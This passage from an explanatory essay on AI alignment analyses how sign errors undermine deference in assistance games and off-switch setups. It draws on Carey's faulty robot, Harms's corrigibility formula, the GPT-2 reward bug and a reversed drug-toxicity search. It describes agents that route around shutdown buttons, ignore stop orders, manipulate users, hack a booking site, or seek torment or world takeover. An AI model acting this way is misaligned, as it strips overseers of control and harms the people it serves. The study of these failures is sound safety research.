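Giving Alice only some of the missing information can instead make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when Alice can see only the first digit. When she can see the whole number, the assistant's best plan is to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she decides less often. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also make the assistant ask less.

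In these examples, Alice gains on average when the assistant bypasses her, because it knows the payoffs. Suppose instead that running old code on version 2.0 also destroys files she needs, for a payoff of −20, and the assistant doesn't know this. If it always asked, and she knew the true payoffs, she would refuse on both versions and get 0. Under the plan above, it never asks about old code, so she has no chance to warn it, and her average payoff is (3 − 20 + 0 + 5) / 4 = −3.

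### When learning corrects an error and when it locks the error in

The heating assistant shows when learning from people is better than a fixed target. Alice prefers 20 degrees, but the designers' best guess is 22. A heater with a fixed target of 22 costs her 4 points an hour until someone changes it. The assistant also starts at 22, but it treats this as an uncertain guess and gives it the same weight as one reading of the dial. After n readings, its estimate is

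(22 + n × average reading) / (n + 1)

The table compares what happens if Alice sets the dial, on average, to the temperature she wants with what happens if she sets it to 25 to warm the room faster. In both cases, the assistant assumes that she sets it to the temperature she wants.

| Readings | Estimate if she sets the dial to 20 | Hourly loss | Estimate if she sets it to 25 | Hourly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
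| 0 | 22.0 | 4.00 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 1.00 | 23.5 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 20.2 | 0.04 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| 99 | 20.02 | 0.0004 | 24.97 | 24.7 |

With the right human model, the assistant soon removes almost all of the designers' error, but with the wrong one, its error grows with each reading until Alice's loss is about six times what it would be with the fixed heater. In the long run, learning reduces the loss if the bias in the human model is smaller than the error in the designers' original guess. Here learning increases the loss because the bias is 5 degrees and the original error is 2. If Alice overshot by only 1 degree, the assistant would end up with an error of 1 degree, half the fixed target's.

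The assistant also becomes harder to correct as it learns. Suppose that after 99 readings Alice tells it she wants 20 degrees, and it counts this as one more reading. Its estimate falls only from 24.97 to 24.92. Someone could reset the fixed heater in one adjustment, if it allowed the change. If developers then freeze the assistant's estimate, Alice's complaints won't change it, and the fixed target will be worse than the developers' original guess.

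The designers could instead make the assistant uncertain about its human model. Suppose the assistant thinks she is equally likely to set the dial to what she wants or to overshoot by 5 degrees. It can't tell which is true from the dial readings alone. But if she then says she wants 20, and the assistant expects such statements to be off by about 2 degrees, the probability that she overshoots rises to about 96%. This works because her statement is a different kind of evidence from her use of the dial, and the assistant interprets it correctly. It wouldn't work if the assistant had never considered that people might overshoot.

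Anca Dragan, who has worked on several of these studies and on AI safety at Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) argues that agents should stay uncertain about the reward function instead of settling on a single estimate. This helps when the evidence leaves a question open, such as when an agent has seen people approve of a little persuasion but doesn't know whether they would approve of a lot. It doesn't help if people's feedback is systematically biased.

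In one of her examples, a user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking site and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up, but would have objected if they had known how the system got it. If the system assumes that people know what they are approving, more feedback like this makes it more confident that the user wants it to hack booking sites. A system with the fixed target of getting the user a table might also hack the site, but it wouldn't take the user's approval as evidence that they wanted it to.

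Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it lacked information about what people value. Language models now have such information, so designers could try asking a model what people want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. She considers this promising but unreliable. In her example, when she asked a model for a yes or no with an explanation, it rejected a plan to make people merely believe they were happy, but it approved the plan when she asked for only a yes or no.

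## Whether deference survives a sign error

An assistant with a wrong model of Alice is still trying to help her, but a sign error can make it work against her, and she then depends on being able to stop it. Programmers do make such errors. *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* describes one that occurred in training at OpenAI. Whether people can still stop the agent depends on where the error is. It can be in what the agent wants, in how it interprets people's answers, in a built-in rule that makes it obey, or in a fixed target.

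### A flipped payoff

In the off-switch game, Rob can book a hotel at once, ask Alice and wait, or switch itself off. The booking is worth U to Alice. The designers meant Rob to maximise U, but a stray minus sign makes it maximise −U. Rob still correctly predicts that Alice will approve the booking if U is zero or more and press the switch otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't analyse this case, so the derivation here is new, but it uses only their payoffs.

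If Rob books at once, it expects −E[U]. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers, the booking goes ahead only when Alice would benefit, so Rob expects −E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

−E[max(U, 0)] ≤ −E[U] and −E[max(U, 0)] ≤ 0

Deferring is therefore never better than acting or switching off, and it is worse than both if Rob thinks U could be either positive or negative. This reverses the off-switch theorem, because Alice vetoes exactly the bookings that the flipped Rob wants to make.

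Suppose U is equally likely to be any value from −60 to 40. There is a 40% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and the booking would then be worth 20 to her on average, so E[max(U, 0)] = 0.4 × 20 = 8.

| Rob's move | Value to a correct Rob | Value to a flipped Rob |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | −10 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 8 | −8 |

The correct Rob gains 8 by asking instead of taking its next best option, while the flipped Rob would lose 18. Alice saves some amount by blocking bad plans and gains some amount from good ones. A correct agent's gain from deferring is the smaller of these two amounts, and a flipped agent's loss is the larger.

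With the sign flipped, greater uncertainty makes deferring to Alice worse for Rob. If Rob thinks U could be anything from −110 to 90, the average is still −10, but the flipped Rob's loss from deferring rises from 18 to 30.25. Designers who made Rob very unsure of Alice's preferences, hoping to keep it cautious, would have given it a stronger reason to avoid her.

Her mistakes don't make Rob defer either. Let π(U) be the chance that she approves a booking worth U. If she is at least as likely to approve a better booking as a worse one, E[π(U) × U] is at least E[π(U)] × E[U]. The flipped Rob therefore expects at most −E[π(U)] × E[U] from deferring, which can't exceed what it expects from the better of acting and switching off. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 5 to Rob in the example, less than the 10 it expects from booking.

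A flipped agent doesn't always do harm. Rob's original hotel had a value between −40 and 60, and a flipped Rob would expect −10 from booking it, so it would switch itself off. But an agent that can choose among many hotels will look for ones that Alice would hate. If it can also ask her without being bound by the answer, it can use her objections to choose. With the hotel in the table, it would book only after a "no", so she would lose 0.6 × 30 = 18 points on average, compared with 10 if it never asked.

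### A flipped reading of approval

Suppose Rob wants what is good for Alice but believes that she approves bookings that would harm her and blocks ones that would help. For the original hotel, Rob expects her to approve only in the 40% of cases where U is negative, when the booking is worth −20 on average. Rob therefore expects −8 from deferring and 10 from booking immediately, and it books without asking.

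Rob sees the same three values as with the flipped payoff and makes the same choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a related result for agents whose belief about U is normally distributed. Such an agent won't defer if it thinks that, on average, people become less likely to approve a plan as the plan gets better.

The two errors have very different results for Alice. The misreading Rob still picks hotels that it expects her to like, but without her veto this booking gains her 10 points on average, compared with 18 if Rob had asked and obeyed. The danger grows if Rob can ask first and then do as it likes. It will treat "no" as encouragement and "yes" as a warning, so it will do the opposite of what she says, expecting a gain of 18 when she will actually lose 8.

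Watching Alice for longer wouldn't reveal the sign error to Rob. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. If a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, reversing both fits it equally well. Alice may book seaside hotels because she likes them and pursues what she likes, or because she hates them and pursues what she hates. Each booking is equally likely under both theories, so if Rob starts 99% sure of the reversed theory, it will still be 99% sure after ten thousand bookings.

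A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument for this is semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the computer language used to write the theories. Designers therefore have to supply an assumption, such as that people usually pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, which suggests that they already share assumptions of this kind. Designers could probably agree on this one too, but if a programmer enters it with the wrong sign, Alice's behaviour gives Rob no reason to doubt it.

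The same symmetry means that two sign errors can cancel. If Rob wants to maximize −U and also thinks that Alice approves whatever is bad for her, it expects her to approve exactly the bookings it wants. It therefore defers to her, and she gets the same result as with a correct Rob.

### An inverted obedience rule

Designers can also build in a rule that makes Rob ask Alice every time and do what she says, whatever it expects to gain. If a programmer inverts the rule, Rob does the opposite of what she says. With the original hotel, she loses 8 points on average instead of gaining 18.

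This error is easier to find and work around than a flipped payoff. Pressing the stop button once before release would expose it. Even after release, Alice can get her 18 points back by saying the opposite of what she means, because the rule responds only to her words. Reversing her answers would not help against a flipped payoff. If Rob maximized −U and accounted for the reversal, it would defer to her when she said "yes" to hotels she would hate, and book them.

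A test that looks only at results could miss an inverted rule. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the reverse of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it also works out what the user really wants. But when the user simply wants the chatbot to obey, its average payoff is −1, while shutting down would give 0. Carey and Everitt therefore define obedience by what the agent would do if someone gave the order, even when that person would normally say nothing. To check for an inverted rule, developers have to vary the order and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

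An agent may also learn its obedience rule, as in Nayebi's design, which gives deference the largest weight among five scores. Suppose training reverses only the deference score. With the example weights used earlier, the assistant can now score as much as 20 + 10 + 1 = 31 for acting without approval, and no more than −20 + 10 + 1 = −9 for waiting. Because the deference weight is so large, the assistant is guaranteed not to wait. But the other four scores keep their signs, so it still has reason to tell the truth, leave its off switch working and avoid large side effects. Separate scores can therefore limit the effect of a sign error, unlike a single goal.

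### A flipped fixed target

An agent with a fixed target has no incentive to defer, whether the target has the right sign or the wrong one. Suppose a plan scores 10 by the agent's target, and people would allow it with probability a. Acting without asking is worth 10 to the agent, and asking first is worth 10a, which is never more than 10.

The sign affects how much the agent would lose by asking. If the target is roughly right, people might approve the plan 95% of the time, and the agent would lose only 0.5 by asking. It might ask anyway if getting around them took more effort than that was worth. If the target has the wrong sign, people might approve only 5% of the time, and the agent would lose 9.5 by asking. So the agent has the strongest reason to avoid people when the sign is wrong, which is when they most need to stop it.

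In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that any agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction has some reason to make human overrides less likely, even if the goal is benign. Clark exempts agents that are truly uncertain about their objectives, provided they meet the conditions of the off-switch research. The flipped Rob shows why those conditions matter. It is uncertain about U and models Alice correctly, but still avoids her because it wants U to be low.

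A fixed target has the advantage that designers can read it. Someone checking the heater's formula might notice that −(T − 20)² has lost its minus sign. In an assistance agent, the sign error may be in a reward formula with unknown parameters, in the assumptions about how people choose, or in the code that connects the two.

### Carey's faulty robot

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a series of small games in which a robot learns from a human but may have a sign error in its reward function. In the first game, the robot chooses between a safe route, worth 1 to the human, and a risky route, worth 2 − 52θ. The risky route is equally likely to be worth 2 (θ = 0) or −50 (θ = 1). Only the human knows θ. She recommends a route, and the robot then decides.

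The robot has a 90% chance of having the right formula. Otherwise its formula is 2 + 52θ, which values the risky route at either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ, as a robot in an assistance game should be. But this formula rates the risky route above the safe one for both values of θ, so nothing the human could tell the robot about θ would change its choice. The robot assumes that she makes a mistake less than 1% of the time, and if she recommends the safe route, it concludes that she has made one.

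The table shows what happens if the human always recommends the better route.

| Robot | θ | Probability | Route taken | Value to the human | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 | 0.45 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 | −2.50 |

The average is −1.05, so she would do better not to use the robot. No other way of giving orders would make the average positive, because she can't prevent the loss of 50 in the last row and never gets more than 2 in the others.

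A bigger error, reversing every payoff, would have been harmless in this game. The faulty robot would then have scored the safe route at −1 and the risky route at −2 or 50. Carey's robots assume that the human recommends whatever is best by the robot's own formula. If she recommended the safe route, this robot would infer that θ was 0, the only case in which it scores that route higher. It would then take the safe route, because its mistake about θ would cancel its reversal of her interests. Carey's sign error does damage because it affects only one term of the formula, so the robot cannot make sense of her objection.

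### Adding a shutdown button

Carey next lets the human order a shutdown once the robot has started on the risky route. Shutting down has a value of 0. The faulty robot ignores the order because it expects either 2 or 54 if it carries on, so the loss of 50 still occurs in 5% of cases.

The result improves if programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to and let it use its own judgement about everything else. The human can then always recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A correct robot takes the safe route, and she gets 1. A faulty robot takes the risky route and stops when ordered to, and she gets 0. Her average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

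She can do even better by letting the robot take the risky route when θ is 0, which raises the average to 1.45. But the simpler policy is enough to show Carey's point that a hard-coded rule can protect against an error in the reward formula, because the robot doesn't use the formula to decide whether to obey.

The protection disappears if the robot can reach its destination without passing the point where she can stop it. The faulty robot expects an average of 28 from the risky route. If it knows there is a 0.5% chance that she will order a shutdown by mistake, passing that point reduces that average by 0.14, so the robot goes around it. This doesn't involve disobeying an order, since she never has the chance to give one. The loss of 50 then returns in 5% of cases, and the overall average is negative again whatever she does.

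### Paying the robot to shut down

Carey then tries to compensate the robot for shutting down. In the conference version of the paper (Carey, 2018), the robot gets a reward of 100, which is more than any route could be worth to it, so the faulty robot no longer avoids the button. But the correct robot also gets more reward from shutting down than from any route. Both robots shut themselves down, and the human gets nothing.

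Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which gives the robot compensation equal to the reward it would have expected if it had carried on from the button. The compensation is calculated with the faulty formula, but that is no problem in itself, because the robot only has to regard the amount as fair. The robot passes the button and accepts shutdown if going round reduces its reward by 0.01, but avoids the button if going round adds 0.01.

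| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Average value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Hard-coded rule, no way round | Obeys | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded rule, free way round | Avoids the button | Negative |
| The same, with a payment of 100 | Shuts itself down, as the correct robot also does | 0 |
| Matched payment, going round costs 0.01 | Obeys | 0.9 |
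| Matched payment, going round earns 0.01 | Avoids the button | Negative |

(The two results of 0.9 are for the simple policy of always recommending the safe route.)

The robot's expected payoff differs by only 0.02 between the last two rows, but one of them includes a 5% chance of losing 50. Carey thinks a small gain from avoiding the button is as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. Designers could make the reward match whatever the robot would get by avoiding the button, but the robot would then be exactly indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. They could tell it to let the human break ties, but she would then have to decide every time it could shut down, because it would always be indifferent.

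Carey's examples prove that a sign error can defeat deference, but they don't show that it usually will. He chose the payoffs so that one rare failure outweighs everything else. If the worst case were −10 instead of −50, with the faulty formula changed to match, the first game would average 0.95 without any button. The 10% error rate is also an assumption. The faulty robot ignores the human because every value of θ it considers possible makes her order look wrong, and this reason doesn't depend on the numbers Carey chose.

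### The case for a broader prior

Carey's faulty robot assigns no probability to its formula being wrong. Defenders of assistance games can reply, much as Stuart Russell replied to Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten, that its designers should have made it assign some probability to the correct formula too.

The reply works well in Carey's game. Suppose the human recommends the wrong route 0.4% of the time, and the faulty robot initially gives the correct formula a 1% chance. If she recommends the safe route, that chance rises to about 56%, because the recommendation makes sense under the correct formula and would be a rare mistake under the faulty one. The robot now values the risky route at about −15, so it obeys. If the initial chance is only 0.1%, one recommendation isn't enough, but a second independent one raises the chance to about 97%.

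One commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists this as a standard remedy, along with models that can grow more complex as data arrives and forms of Bayesian updating designed to handle wrong models. A researcher who advised on the post adds that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. As far as he knows, the inventors of assistance games never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions, but he thinks the criticism still matters. A robot convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream might respond to a plea for chocolate by deciding that the person has a bias against admitting they love vanilla.

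Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem applies if the prior and the reward function contain no errors, but he argues that designers can't rely on this. The robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values would take far too much computation. Designers would have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and leave room for everything the robot might later have to learn. A shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so Carey thinks it shouldn't depend on all of them working.

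He also describes an error that a broad prior over rewards wouldn't fix. In his example, a robot can't tell two actions apart. The human always orders the better one, and the robot always performs the worse one. To check for missing features, Milli and colleagues have a robot obey at first and test whether its model explains the orders. That check wouldn't catch this error, because the robot sees the human order the same action every time and predicts it perfectly. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order while believing that it obeys.

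A prior can also include the truth and still lead to a bad choice. In an example from Carey and Everitt, a person wants one of three things, and an agent can interfere with the person's report before acting on it. The agent considers two theories. In one, interference shifts the report by one place, and in the other it has no effect. If the agent thinks the first theory is more likely, it interferes and then corrects for the shift. If the second theory is true, the correction makes it choose wrongly, and its expected payoff is −2/3. An agent that left the person alone and followed the report would get 2/3 under either theory. Giving the truth some probability helps only if the agent receives the right evidence before it commits.

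*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from signals. It reaches much the same conclusions as the original off-switch game, but it assumes that both players know the prior. The paper acknowledges that this is unlikely in real applications and leaves the effect of other priors to future work.

### A small part that has to be right

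Carey would rather rely on a small shutdown module whose code people could check rigorously. The module should be able to override the rest of the robot, and the robot should have a small incentive to keep it and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. This should hold even if programmers have made large mistakes in the reward function, the prior or the list of actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *New paper*, its announcement of the result, that designers need this extra safeguard even when an agent learns its utility function.

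The module could contain a sign error too, but programmers would have far less code to check, and they could test it by giving a shutdown order. It is harder to give the robot the right incentives towards the module without using the faulty reward function. Carey and Everitt's own proposal has this problem. Their agent maximises a task reward under three constraints: it must obey shutdown orders, make sure people ask for shutdown when they should, and ensure that shutting down does no harm on average. Designers can define obedience without saying what people value. But the other two constraints refer to people's true utility function, so a sign error there would reverse the agent's idea of when people should stop it. The agent would still obey them, but it might encourage them to block its good plans and fail to warn them about the bad ones.

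Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which adds a small bonus for accepting correction, does part of what Carey wanted. It would leave the mistaken formula in Carey's faulty robot, so the robot would still choose the risky route. But the robot would get the bonus for stopping when told to, whatever it thought the route was worth, so a sign error in its goal wouldn't make it refuse. It would refuse if the bonus had the wrong sign, even if the goal were correct.

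The transformation wouldn't solve Carey's last game. If bypassing the button gained the robot 0.01, its reward would still include that gain, so the robot would bypass it. Hudson's requirement that interference always reduce the agent's reward would rule this out, but developers would have to find every way to bypass the button and measure its effect on reward using the robot's own reward function, including the sign error.

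## How bad the opposite of each goal would be

When people can't stop an agent with a sign error, the harm depends on what the error makes it seek. A heater with this error can only make a room too hot, but a powerful agent that also fully understood human values would seek whatever people hate most.

### One minus sign from the worst outcome

Let V be a complete and correct description of human values. Suppose V is 100 for a flourishing future, 0 for a quick death for everyone and −1,000 for endless torment. An agent that maximises V and can bring about any of these futures chooses the flourishing one. If the sign of V flips, the agent maximises −V and chooses torment.

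An agent that makes as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone for raw materials, which scores 0. If the sign of its goal flips, it avoids paperclips. It might still kill everyone to stop anyone from ever making one, but it would have no reason to torment them. The paperclip goal is terrible, but its opposite is fairly mild compared with the terrible opposite of V, the ideal goal.

If the chance of a flip is p, the agent meant to maximise V has an expected score of 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p. This is positive if p is below about 9%. If torment scores −100 million instead of −1,000, p has to be below about one in a million.

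Yudkowsky uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. He argues that designers should keep AI systems far from any design that would cause such an outcome, so that no simple error can turn one into the other. An agent that maximises V fails this test, because flipping one sign would make it maximise −V. It is also open to extortion, because the most effective way to threaten it is with the outcome where V is lowest, and this makes it more likely that someone will bring that outcome about.

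Designers can't keep this distance from every catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks any system powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. A calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is also close to one that answers −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. But with most simple goals, an agent would kill people and do nothing worse. To cause a fate worse than death, it would have to pick out particular, very bad outcomes. Few designs do this, so designers have a better chance of avoiding all the designs that do.

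### A decoy for a reversed agent

Designers could try adding a decoy to the goal. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent maximises U = V + W, where, under W, the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flips, the agent fills the universe with copies of that paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Extortionists would also threaten to print the string instead of threatening people.

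Yudkowsky rejects this because an agent with the right sign would remove the decoy. The string would appear only because the agent's goal includes it, so the agent can prevent that by deleting it from the goal. Suppose W scores the paper at −1 million, U scores torment at −1,000, and the agent is building a successor whose sign has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping. If the successor keeps the decoy, a flip leads to the paper, and the expected loss under U is 1 point. If the successor has only V, a flip leads to torment, and the expected loss is 0.001 points. The agent therefore leaves the decoy out. A reversed agent will choose the decoy only if it scores worse than torment, but that same scoring gives a correct agent a reason to risk torment instead.

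Yudkowsky also considers a decoy event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so deleting the decoy would no longer prevent the event. The designers would have to weight W so that the agent made only a small effort to prevent the event and didn't neglect everything else.

He prefers a task-limited system that never represents the outcomes people consider worse than death. It would avoid all large effects that its operators hadn't approved, so it wouldn't need a list of terrible ones. Flipping the sign of its goal, even after deleting parts of that goal, wouldn't make it pursue anything worse than paperclips.

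This argument counts against assistance games and any other early system that tries to learn human values in general, because an agent with enough information to work out V can also work out the lowest point of V.

### Tomasik's near misses

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on Reducing Suffering, calls an AI system a near miss if its values are almost those of humanity but slightly wrong. His simplest example is a flipped sign, which he compares to a typing error from the 2016 US presidential election. An aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether an email about Podesta's account was really from Google. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers who had sent the email got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

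In Tomasik's other main example, which doesn't involve a reversal, people ask an AI system to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands how happy minds work and creates vast numbers of creatures with severe mental illness. He expects much less suffering per creature in this case than if the goal's sign were flipped, because the system's goal isn't to cause suffering.

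He then asks whether it could be harmful to give an AI system a concern for suffering. Suppose the most suffering anyone could create is 1, and the future will contain 10^-6 by default. A system that cares about suffering can remove at most this amount, but if the sign of its concern flips, it creates the full 1. If the chance of a flip is p, the expected suffering is at least p, so adding the concern increases expected suffering if p is more than one in a million.

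The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Tomasik offers 10^-6 only as an illustration. The threshold would rise to one in a thousand if the default were 10^-3, or to one in ten thousand if the default stayed at 10^-6 but a reversed system created only 1% of the possible suffering. The calculation also leaves out happiness, which a system with the right sign could create in enormous amounts, and assumes that a system without this concern has no other values whose reversal would lead to the same suffering.

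Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects that it is quite positive among people who can research such questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI system. The asymmetry is easier to defend than the number. Paperclips and suffering are both rare compared with what is possible, so a system that mistakenly minimised paperclips couldn't remove many, while one that mistakenly maximised suffering could add a great deal.

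The same reasoning implies that the risk of a near miss peaks somewhere between no research on aligning AI with human values and perfect research. With no such research, AI systems would have goals like making paperclips and there would be almost no risk of a near miss, while perfect research would prevent near misses altogether. But this covers only the risk of near misses. Tomasik notes that a near-miss system might at least avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maximiser might simulate minds in pain if that helped it make paperclips.

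### GPT-2 and the text its raters disliked most

OpenAI accidentally ran a small experiment of this kind. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue excerpts from books in a "positive and happy" way. They trained a reward model on raters' choices of the best of four continuations, and told the raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

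The training maximised the usual RLHF objective, a learned score minus a penalty that keeps the text close to natural language:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here r is the score, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to it.

A bug introduced during a code reorganisation flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues say that flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. With both flipped, the model learned to write natural text with negative sentiment, and it soon produced only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the excerpt.

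OpenAI never published the exact error. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by the writer Jai, offers a plausible reconstruction. In that account, the faulty code flipped the sign of both the penalty and the total, so the penalty flipped twice and kept its original sign, while the reward flipped once and was reversed.

| Quantity the training maximises | Text that scores highest |
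|---|---|
| r − β × log(π / ρ), as intended | Natural text that raters like |
| −r + β × log(π / ρ), everything reversed | Unnatural text that raters dislike |
| −r − β × log(π / ρ), only the reward reversed | Natural text that raters dislike |

In the third version, full optimisation makes each text's probability proportional to ρ × e^(−r/β) instead of the usual ρ × e^(r/β). As a rough example, suppose 1% of the original model's continuations are explicit and score −3, the rest score 0, and β is ⅓. Explicit text then makes up about 99% of the output, whereas with the right sign it would almost disappear.

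OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described the result as "maximally bad output". It was bad only by the standard that the raters had taught the reward model, and far worse text exists. But the model did settle on the kind of text that the instructions had singled out for the lowest ratings, which would have been less likely if the instructions hadn't mentioned it.

The researchers were asleep during the training and found the problem only when it had finished. In Jai's reconstruction, raters kept giving the explicit text low ratings. Each low rating taught the reward model more about what they disliked, which the bug caused the training to reward. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker in Toyota's factories stop the production line. A rater could then have stopped the training without relying on the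 reversed reward.

### A reversed toxicity penalty

In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery software company reversed part of their software's goal to find out how easily someone could misuse it. The software invents molecules and scores them as possible medicines, with a penalty for any that it predicts will be toxic. The researchers turned that penalty into a reward. Within six hours, the software had proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for likely danger, including one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many others that it predicted would be deadlier.

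These were predictions, and the researchers didn't make any of the molecules. They also used some expert knowledge to set up the search, so the reversal took slightly more than changing one sign. But the software needed no new ability to find dangerous molecules, because it had already learned to recognise them in order to avoid them. As with GPT-2, the reversal didn't change the other part of the score, so the software could still produce plausible results.

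### The minus sign in Harms's formula

In his mathematical definition of corrigibility, Max Harms put the minus sign there deliberately. He wanted to reward an AI system for giving its principal power, and he measured power by how much better things turn out for people when their actions express their own values instead of random ones. In a simplified form, his formula is

power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

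Here f(a, b) is the outcome the system brings about for someone who has values a and acts as a person with values b would. The v in front of each outcome means that the outcome is scored according to values v. Both v and v′ are separate draws from a fixed range of values that people might have.

The first term rewards the system for doing what the person asks for through their action. The second term sets a baseline, so that people have zero power if their choices make no difference. In the second term, the system sees only v′, not v. Harms therefore reasoned that the system couldn't set out to harm v in particular, and that its best plan would be to do as people asked.

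He later noticed that the system doesn't need to know v, because some outcomes are bad by almost any values. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer a red room or a blue one. Her favourite colour is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0. The system can also wreck the room, which is worth −100 whichever colour she prefers. An obedient system paints the room in the colour she asks for. A treacherous system obeys if her request doesn't match her real preference and wrecks the room if it does.

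| | v and v′ are the same | v and v′ differ | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient system | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| Treacherous system | −100 − (−100) = 0 | 10 − (−100) = 110 | 55 |

When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so the system loses nothing by wrecking the room. When they differ, the first term contains a request that doesn't match Alice's preference, and the system gains 10 by obeying it. The second term always contains a request that matches her preference. The system wrecks the room in that case and gains 100, because the formula subtracts this term.

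Real people usually ask for what they want. If Alice likes red and asks for red, the obedient system gives her 10 and the treacherous one gives her −100. Harms concluded that, on a larger scale, a system that maximised this formula would take over the world and ruin it by the standards of as many people as possible.

Removing the second term fixes the example. The obedient system then scores 10, and the treacherous one scores an average of −45, because half the requests match. But Harms worries that, without the baseline, a system that receives an ambiguous order might do whatever suits most possible values, such as gathering power until the order becomes clear. He also tried a version that draws a third set of values, but it kept the minus sign and made the formula even more complicated, so he discarded the formula altogether.

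Harms had warned readers not to trust his mathematics, and he admits that few people checked it closely. None of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed the flaw, which he found himself while working through a toy problem. He takes this as very weak evidence that sign errors could really cause extreme suffering. He advises extreme care with any minus sign in front of a term that stands for human values.

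### What the harmful cases have in common

Harmful opposites occur with both kinds of goal.

| System | Kind of goal | What the goal contains about people's dislikes | Effect of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Outcome-based | Nothing | Avoids paperclips |
| Agent that maximises V | Outcome-based | Everything | Seeks the worst outcome |
| Drug-discovery software | Outcome-based | Which molecules are likely to be toxic | Proposes toxic molecules |
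| GPT-2 | Learned from raters | Which text raters reject | Writes that text |
| Agent with a rule to obey orders | Deference-based | Only the order itself | Does the opposite of the order |
| Agent that infers preferences | Deference-based | Whatever it has learned | Seeks what people dislike |
| Harms's formula | Deference-based | What most people would hate | Ruins the world |

Whether the goal defers to people therefore matters less than how much it contains about what they dislike. The drug-discovery software had a narrow, fixed target, but one part of it described a way to hurt people. The obedience rule is deferential, but its opposite is fairly mild because the rule contains no list of things that Alice would hate. (An agent that already knew such a list from elsewhere might still use it to decide what the opposite of her order was.)

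Reversing the goal is a particular problem for an agent that infers preferences, because the agent can do more harm as it learns. If Alice has complained to her hotel assistant about noise and mould, a reversed assistant can look for a hotel with both. An assistant that knew nothing about her could only guess what she dislikes.

Designers can leave some of this information out. Yudkowsky suggests that people who label examples for a task-limited system could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". A system whose goal was reversed would then have no reason to choose torment over a quick death, though he warns that it might still work out people's true values in some other way. But a system with the right goal would also have no reason to prefer a quick death to torment, so it would have to leave such choices to its operators.

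Tomasik makes a similar observation about moral theories. A goal that counts both happiness and suffering has the same worst case as one that counts only suffering. A goal that counts only happiness has a much milder opposite, a universe without happiness, but even with the right sign, it gives no reason to reduce suffering for its own sake.

### When a reversal doesn't produce the opposite

Other experiments suggest that reversing a training signal doesn't reliably reverse behaviour. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only wrong answers still raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

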